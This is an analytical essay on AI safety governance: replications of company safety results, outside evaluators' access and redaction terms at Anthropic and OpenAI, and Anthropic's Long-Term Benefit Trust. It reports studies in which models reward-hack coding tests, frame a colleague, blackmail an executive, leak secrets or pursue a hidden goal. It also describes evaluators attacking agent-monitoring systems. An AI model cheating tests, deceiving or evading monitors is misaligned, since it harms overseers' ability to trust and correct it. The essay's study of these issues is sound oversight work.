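Replication can only check findings on questions that someone chose to study. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues looked for gaps in the published work of five AI companies and six US universities. They used an AI model to pick out 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 on generative AI. They also separately searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses, such as medicine and finance, and to problems such as misinformation and persuasion. These areas accounted for only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

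The overall difference is small, but the differences on some topics are larger. Misinformation and medical uses each made up about 1.5% of universities' generative AI papers, compared with 0.5 to 0.6% of companies'. Hallucinations and other errors made up 1.6% of companies' papers and 0.8% of universities'. Behavioural problems such as sycophancy and persuasion made up about 0.4% of each group's papers, and the search found no paper on addiction to AI systems or relationships with them.

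This pattern is consistent with companies studying the faults their customers complain about, but commercial interest doesn't seem to explain every gap, since universities neglected behavioural problems just as much. Strauss and colleagues partly blame a preoccupation with existential risk. Lack of access is another plausible reason, because companies hold the records of how people use their products. The figures are also rough, because a keyword search misses papers that use other words, and the sample ends in March 2025 and leaves out system cards (companies' reports on their tests of new models).

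Research on social media may be biased in which questions it studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with industry ties were unusually common in work on how users share misinformation and scarce in work on platform dynamics. They can't show that funding caused this, but a company would presumably prefer research on its users' mistakes to research on its own design. Replication might not reveal this bias, because each paper on users' mistakes could replicate perfectly.

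A company may discourage its researchers from studying a risk. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company hid research on risks to children. They said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers against collecting sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual-reality devices, and that the company had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If researchers never collected the data, outsiders cannot reanalyse it and would have to run a new study.

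### Outside replications of AI safety results

Researchers have replicated some companies' safety results. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned "reward hacking" on coding tasks, meaning they passed tests by cheating instead of doing the task, went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute. They had no access to the weights or training details of Anthropic's model Claude, so they used four openly available models.

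In one version of the experiment, the researchers described the possible cheats in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most settings. In another version, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats. Two of the four models then learned to cheat.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The most misaligned run in the second version averaged 12.8% across six tests, but most of that came from a 65% rate on one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. Two of the models also became more misaligned after reading the invented documents, before any training on the coding tasks. This increase, which Anthropic had not seen, suggests that the documents may cause part of the effect.

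The replication therefore supports the claim that models readily learn to cheat, but suggests that whether cheating leads to general misbehaviour depends on the model and its training. It doesn't refute Anthropic's result for Claude, because the models and training differed. Golechha and colleagues also found that the original tests could count gibberish or confused answers as misaligned, and changed the grading to correct this. In this case, the outside replication's findings were less alarming than the company's.

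*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a smaller replication. Anthropic had published scenarios in which AI models, acting as agents in a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an executive or leaked secrets to a competitor. The paper reran one blackmail scenario and one leaking scenario while testing a prompting technique meant to improve ethical reasoning. The models took the harmful action in 0% of runs in all 16 combinations tested, both with and without the technique. Some answers to the blackmail scenario hit the length limit before the model had finished refusing.

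The researchers had registered in advance that a result of zero everywhere would mean the scenarios could not measure the technique's effect. They did not conclude that Anthropic's warning was exaggerated or that the problem had gone away, and they called for harder and less public scenarios. Models may have been exposed to the published scenarios in their training data, or developers may have trained against them. After the replication, passing these scenarios is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

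In a third project, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to pursue a hidden goal. This replication would not count as independent, because Anthropic published it on its own research blog and the team included researchers from the original study. The project is mainly useful to outsiders because they can download the model and data and test whether an auditing technique finds the hidden goal.

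### Access, money and incentives

These cases suggest that outsiders can test a company's general claims about how AI behaves more easily than its claims about a particular closed model, which are usually the ones that matter for a release. METR's work inside Anthropic is one attempt to get around this problem. Outsiders also sometimes have very little time to test a model, as when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days.

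Published data would help with reanalysis, but even in medicine little is available. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that only 5 of 409 industry-sponsored trials had openly available data. Ethics rules can also prevent replication. Journals often let companies publish experiments on users without approval from an ethics board, but university researchers usually need that approval. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that academics may therefore be unable to repeat a company's experiment even if they have the means.

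Using a company's methods saves work but makes a replication less independent. Golechha and colleagues took their prompts and the starting point for their six tests from Anthropic's paper, and generated their documents with Anthropic's published software. This was sensible, because a different result would otherwise have been even harder to interpret. But any flaw they didn't notice in those materials would have carried over into the replication. A second team would add more by using its own tests.

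A replicator who is independent of the original researchers can still have a stake in the result. US government scientists found that diesel exhaust was linked to lung cancer in miners. A law required them to release their raw data, and engine manufacturers hired consultants to reanalyse it. According to the epidemiologist David Michaels, whose account the National Academies summarize, the consultants changed the parameters until a positive result became a negative one. Michaels is a committed critic of such firms, and changing an assumption is not necessarily dishonest. But the same could happen in AI if a company paid for a friendly reanalysis of a critic's work, or a rival paid for a hostile one.

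Giving paid researchers the final say over their text may not be enough protection. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* argues that tobacco companies funded work to get favourable messages published, even though academic authors kept final approval. Michaels prefers to make industry pay for research without letting it control the work. His example is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with funding balanced between the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. The central pool that paid auditors in Gujarat worked on a similar principle.

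Replication also needs someone who wants to do it, and a researcher who confirms a known result usually gets less credit than the one who found it. Golechha and colleagues replicated Anthropic's experiment because they wanted to study the cause of its result and first needed to know whether the result held for other models. As far as they knew, nobody had replicated it before. Researchers with this motive will tend to replicate results they hope to build on. A reassuring paragraph in a risk report gives them much less to build on, so a funder who wants it checked will probably have to pay for that specifically.

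## Outside evaluators' access to AI companies

Golechha and colleagues had to replicate Anthropic's experiment without access to Claude. An evaluator with the company's permission can examine the model, and perhaps also review the records and talk to the people behind a safety claim. How much this access helps depends on what it covers and what conditions the company sets.

### What each level of access can check

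Access works roughly like a ladder. The table starts with the least access and ends with the most.

| Access | Example of a claim an outsider can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model refuses to help with weapons | What the model could do if someone got past its refusals |
| Model without its safeguards | The model doesn't know enough to help with weapons | Other models, and tests the company ran privately |
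| Internal data and documents | The company's risk report matches its own records | Records the company did not hand over |
| Interviews with staff | Staff follow the written safety procedure | What staff don't know or won't say |
| Employee-like access | The company monitors all its internal use of AI | Areas the company still keeps closed |

A model that refuses 100 dangerous requests may be unable to help with them, or it may be able to help but trained to refuse. Outside evaluators using the public interface can't tell which is true, but those with access to a version without safeguards can. The difference matters because users often find ways around refusals.

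The timing of access matters too. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version come too late, because a model can do harm while it is still in internal use, for instance by tampering with its successor. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and says the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that models may recognise a test, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

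For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning can show whether the model suspects it is being tested. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, which guards against the portfolio blindness that Brundage and colleagues describe.

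Reviewing a company's documents can expose weaknesses that testing its models alone would not. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It judged the evidence inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR published its original review together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

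Interviews help when documents are unclear or incomplete. An evaluator can ask why the company dropped a test, though employees may be guarded if a manager is likely to hear what they said. In October 2025 METR based a review of another Anthropic report partly on internal materials, written answers and conversations with key employees.

Evaluators with employee-like access depend less on what the company chooses to show them. They can also test the company's defences, including its claim that it would catch a misbehaving agent, which is very hard to check from outside. METR's *Updates* describe two such tests in 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both tests found new vulnerabilities.

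### The terms of access

An outside evaluator can have deep access to a company but little independence from it. That independence depends largely on who sets the evaluation's scope, who pays for it, who can redact, delay, or block the report, and who can end the arrangement.

A company that sets the scope of an outside evaluation can steer evaluators toward questions on which it expects to do well, without altering any result. Letting evaluators request a wider scope helps, and letting them publish the company's refusals helps further.

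Being paid by a company gives an evaluator a reason to please it. Gujarat's audit reform dealt with this by paying auditors from a central pool. METR avoids the problem by refusing payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

A redaction right is a company's contractual power to remove material from an evaluator's report before publication. Companies have legitimate reasons to want one, since a report could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, but they can also use it to hide embarrassing results. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports, 20 contain an alarming finding, and companies redact half of these findings. Readers see 90 reports that look reassuring, and 10 of them, or 11%, are reassuring only because of a redaction. If evaluators can disclose that redactions affected their conclusions, readers can identify those 10 and rely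 on the other 80, though they still won't learn what the redacted findings were.

A long delay in publishing a critical report can have the same effect as a veto, because the report may appear only after the company has withdrawn or replaced the model.

A company's power to end its arrangement with outside evaluators can influence them even if the company never uses it. The company can also offer them less access next time. An evaluator whose work depends on that access has some reason to be lenient.

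### METR's assessment at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

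METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because faster AI development could leave people less time to notice and fix dangers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work in total. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of model use), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

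METR saw performance data on Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders normally lack. It did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

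The result depends a good deal on METR's analytical choices. Other reasonable ones gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI would then be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, but much less sure about the share due to AI.

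Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the narrow redactions in the October announcement. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they might help rival companies speed up their own work.

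That reason is plausible but hard to separate from commercial interest. Details of how Anthropic trains models faster would help its competitors, which would be bad for Anthropic and might also be bad for safety. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It did so, published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk. So the redactions seem to have hidden only some of the evidence for METR's conclusions.

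It is harder to judge how much weight the redacted evidence deserves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that this evidence would strengthen the case for acceleration. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that it found none. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who trust METR should probably move somewhat toward its estimate of two, but those who rely only on the published figures have good reason to keep a wider range.

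Anthropic favours this arrangement because, it says, it can't publish everything relevant to safety without helping malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine the confidential material and share their reasoned conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, is wary of relying on such judgements. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. A financial auditor can keep a client's records confidential because accounting has standards that other people understand. If the evidence on AI risk stays private, other researchers can't help to develop such standards. This seems right about methods, and it suggests that companies should publish their test designs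 even if they withhold sensitive training details.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

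The public sentence was not false, because it matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. Nobody has shown that commercial interest caused the omission, so it would be premature to call this findings capture. Still, the public version was the more reassuring one, and only someone who could read both versions could have found the difference.

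In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. Cotra went further. Based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety framework, she wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

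The two halves of METR's conclusion are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger is high. But the dispute shows how much can depend on a small difference in a finding. Anthropic's wording suggests that it treated a doubling as the threshold. If so, an estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty means the true value is roughly as likely to be above the threshold as below it, and whoever decides how to round the estimate influences whether the company's own rule applies. A slightly optimistic reading could then have the same practical effect as an override without anyone breaking a rule.

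### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a pledge similar to Anthropic's on September 12, 2026. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their inner workings. Each of the four works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

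Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff involved and decides on requests for further access. Transluce can report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

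Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or about two person-years if all six are full-time. The team will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens while OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

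These arrangements fall short of the "employee level" access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but saw signs that OpenAI was retreating from the pledge. OpenAI says the pilot is part of meeting its commitments under a White House accord.

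Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction seems especially important because Apollo Research argues that some of the worst dangers may arise at that stage. METR's published assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, drew on scores from unreleased models. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions there. A damaging result about an internal model would therefore reach some people outside management, but not the public.

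Both companies' arrangements are new, and six weeks or even four months may be too short to learn how a large developer works. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. The plan is sensible, but it means Transluce will write its first report while the terms of its second are still open.

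### Research without the company's permission

Outsiders who don't ask for special access avoid many of these conditions. They choose their own questions, and no company can redact their work in advance. But they are mostly limited to the public interface, and the company may object even to their testing there.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven leading developers' policies. None of the developers offered comprehensive protection for outside safety research. Their terms of service often prohibited it, and researchers who tried to bypass a model's safeguards risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. A rule against bypassing safeguards makes sense for ordinary users, but researchers have to try to bypass them to check whether they work.

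The brief proposes a safe harbour, a promise by the company not to punish people who test its systems in good faith. Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have such promises, along with established norms for reporting flaws and safeguards set by the US Department of Justice. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for similar protections in AI.

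A company could reasonably worry that people seeking dangerous information would pose as researchers. It could respond by requiring researchers to report flaws privately first and to keep harmful details out of their papers, though long mandatory delays would bring back the problem of the veto. A safe harbour also gives researchers no additional access. It would protect someone who showed that a released model gives dangerous advice, but would not help anyone find out whether the company already knew.

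### Whether the evaluators are independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the people it assesses, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who lived with or dated a client's employee would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

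Outside evaluators depend on companies, as METR's list of its model evaluations shows. METR carried out 12 of the 15 with the developer's involvement. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR says it occasionally tests models after release without the developer, but evaluating an unreleased model requires the developer's permission.

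METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses significant amounts of free tokens from AI companies. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. Anthropic sets a similar standard, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually limit how soon people can move between an evaluator and the company it examines.

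These rules guard against the influence of payment better than that of friendship or future access. The best evidence that METR can resist such pressure is that it published the critical review of Anthropic's February report in May. Anthropic gave it deeper access in August, which counts against the idea that a company will always punish criticism. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk both times, so nobody yet knows how either organization would behave if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

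An evaluator that refuses company money may instead depend on a few donors. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that the next wave of such money depends on two AI companies going public. If donors' wealth rises and falls with AI companies' share prices, evaluators could have an indirect stake in the companies they assess, even if they take no payment from them.

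METR's own funding looks broader than this. In August 2026, it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, and its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. The list of supporters doesn't give the size of each gift, so a few donors could still provide most of the money. METR's summary of its rule also names employees of AI companies, but not former employees or investors, who may have just as much to gain from a favorable report.

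Gyges's complaint about staffing seems fair for a company of Anthropic's size, but more money and people could fix that problem. Evaluators' closeness to developers is harder to fix, because many of the people who know enough to evaluate frontier models have worked or socialised with those who build them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests are probably the more useful safeguard against this closeness, since a second team with different social ties and donors could rerun them.

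### No power to stop a release

Gyges's point about authority would hold even if evaluators were perfectly independent. METR could publish its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold, but it could not make Anthropic accept this or change its plans. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who also work inside the companies they check. But bank examiners act for a public authority that can give the bank orders and that the bank can't dismiss, while METR works under a contract.

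Publishing a finding can still make it harder for managers to ignore, but redactions weaken this effect. The public may learn too little to put pressure on the company, even though the company itself knows everything its evaluators found.

Someone with more power than the evaluator could use the unredacted evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see METR's full report and should subpoena Anthropic for it. A company's board can get the findings more directly, in confidence and before a launch. Transluce's agreement provides for this at OpenAI, where the Safety and Security Committee receives the complete report and then has to decide what to do with it.

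## Boards and trusts that can overrule management

Directors who receive a damaging report from an outside evaluator must still be able to act on it, and the legal power to decide is often not enough. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, which tends to go to whoever has the information.

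### What a board needs

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (here, the board) has the right to choose a project, and an agent (here, the managers) can propose one. Each can work to find out which project is best. If the board finds out, it makes its own choice. If only the managers find out, the board approves their proposal, as long as the two sides' interests overlap enough to make this better than doing nothing. If nobody finds out, no project goes ahead.

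If the board finds out the answer with probability E and the managers with probability e, the managers effectively decide (1 − E) × e of all cases, although the board has formal authority in every one. The more likely the board is to find out, the less reason the managers have to investigate, so in a simple version of the model e = 1 − E. A board that finds out 20% of the time leaves 64% of decisions to the managers, and in the remaining 16% nobody knows the answer and nothing happens. If the board raises its figure to 50%, the managers decide only 25% of cases, but the share in which nobody knows the answer rises to 25%. Closer oversight therefore has a drawback when the managers' staff do most of the investigating.

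To prevent an override, a board has to learn of the finding, want to act on it, be able to act in time, and survive having done so. This suggests five requirements:

- Someone other than the managers should appoint the board, because managers can otherwise pick people who share their view of the risk.
- The board needs a source of information that the managers don't control.
- It needs a defined veto over releases. The power to dismiss the chief executive covers everything in theory, but it is a slow and drastic way to stop one launch.
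- The people it overrules should not be able to remove it or take away its powers.
- Someone with no stake in the launch should be able to go to court if the company ignores the board's rights.

A weakness in any one of these can make the other four ineffective. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only 33% of the time.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

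Stockholders normally elect a company's directors, and only they can remove or sue them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh the public interest against profit. But this legal form does not make directors answer to the public, as Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. To address this, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees who own no Anthropic stock. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors.

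Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three. An earlier version of the company's charter set the last step for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic phased in this power partly so it could correct mistakes in an experimental structure. The board has since grown to seven seats. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

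Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed that October, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
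| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote also elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders control those seats but not the whole board. The trust can't win a general shareholder vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two further rules. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes follow the split among the public's shares, and the founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

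### Who chooses the trustees and directors

The trust does fairly well on independent appointment. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, but trustees now choose their successors by majority vote. They must consult the company about appointments, and Anthropic (2026) describes new trustees as having no financial stake in the company. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms, so one who becomes unpopular with management needs only the other trustees' support to stay.

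Turnover among the trustees has been high. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Those who had left included Paul Christiano, who founded a nonprofit for AI alignment research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January and had left by October. The four trustees in October were Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October.

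Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That describes its members fairly, but it isn't clearly a fault. Trustees mostly select directors, and someone who has led a central bank through a crisis may be good at finding people who can withstand pressure. But trustees without technical training will depend more on others to explain what a test result means.

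Empty seats can matter as much as the choice of directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood in early October. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him. That left three trust-appointed directors and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could generally break a tie. If the trust's directors had opposed a launch and the others had favoured it, Amodei could have decided the outcome, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority. Filling one of the trust's four seats also requires additional approval, according to Zinner, so the trust can fill only three of the seven board seats on its own.

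### Whether the trust can stop a launch

No published document gives Anthropic's trust a veto over the release of a model. According to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). When Anthropic first described the trust, it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" on advanced AI.

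The trust has a right to advance notice of certain major actions. One is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. Another is the sale of stock carrying at least half of the voting power, for which an earlier charter required five days' notice, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Notice gives the trustees a chance to object through the directors they appointed. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The article appeared four days before the filing, and it may be describing the trust's influence through its directors. Even if it means a separate veto, outsiders cannot tell whether that veto covers releases.

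To stop a launch through the board, the trustees would have to hear about the problem and persuade their directors, who would then have to outvote the others and instruct the chief executive. If those directors refused, the trust could replace them and try again. This might work for a release planned months ahead, but it would probably be too slow for an update that goes from final testing to users within days.

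Directors who want to delay a launch also have to consider the company's bills. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments comes due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and that suppliers have contractual rights over when the company can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner adds that these rights don't show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. Still, a long delay could be expensive enough to worry even a director with no personal stake in the company, because a company that runs short of money can't pursue its public purpose.

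### Who can take the trust's power away

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend Anthropic's trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust could elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this third route a "failsafe", and the required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power.

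*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that anyone who read the unpublished trust agreement might immediately conclude that the trust had no real power. Much depends on the share of votes that stockholders need to use the failsafe, which lets them remove the trust's powers. A 60% threshold would be much easier to reach than a 95% one, particularly if two or three large investors hold much of the stock. The failsafe could weaken the trust even if it were never used, because trustees who expected to lose their powers after one unpopular decision would have a reason not to make it.

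Later evidence made at least the charter look better. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a follow-up based on documents from the State of Delaware, found the voting thresholds for changing the trust and treated the lack of bad news as a small positive sign. On its reading, Class T stock lasts until the trust agrees to convert it, and Anthropic can't disempower the holder while that stock exists. In 2026 loops likewise found nothing in the charter then in force that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The trust also seemed to be party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might limit whom it can appoint.

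The public listing changed who can overrule the trust. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock after the offering, but their shares are non-voting Class N, so there is much less reason than before to worry that they will vote to abolish the trust. The trust's right to elect directors has no expiry date, but it can still be amended. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is consistent with the limited votes that the filing gives to the employees' Class E stock. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

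If Mowshowitz is right, the new arrangement protects the trust better against investors than against insiders. That is a serious weakness in a safeguard against overrides, because the board is supposed to check the decisions of the chief executive and the president, who are both founders. The need for employees' support is a real obstacle, but its size depends on the majority required. Many Anthropic employees worry about AI risk and might side with the trust, but many presumably also own shares and would lose money if a dispute over a launch lowered the share price.

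The trust is also weak on enforcement. Morley and colleagues write that the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough can enforce the trust agreement. These are largely the parties whose interests the trustees are supposed to balance against the public's. The trustees can presumably defend their own voting rights in court as stockholders. But if the trustees neglected the public interest, members of the public would have no obvious way to make them act.

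### Anthropic's case for the trust

Anthropic bases its argument on externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction for people outside it. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but someone harmed by an attack carried out with its model never had a contract with it. The larger these outside effects are, the less reason there is to expect directors chosen by investors to serve the public. Directors chosen by the trust should have better incentives, even if the trustees never contact them about a particular decision.

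On this view, the lack of a veto over individual launches is deliberate. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trust to interfere in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trust should consider rarer questions, such as whether the company's leaders have a reason to test carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. Anthropic also defended the failsafe by arguing that new structures are rarely right on the first try, and said it was not ready to present the trust as an example for others.

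This is a reasonable defence of a body that shapes a company over years. The right to elect most of the directors is valuable because the board selects the chief executive, and few investors in any technology company would give that right up lightly. The defence is weaker when the trust is meant to protect against an override, which may depend on one decision in one week. The trust could add a narrow power for such cases without joining in daily management. For example, a release that breaks the company's own safety framework could require the consent of most trust-appointed directors.

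### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's parent nonprofit had more formal power than Anthropic's trust has now. It chose its own members, and investors could not vote them out. It also controlled the company that built the models and could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, four of its six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

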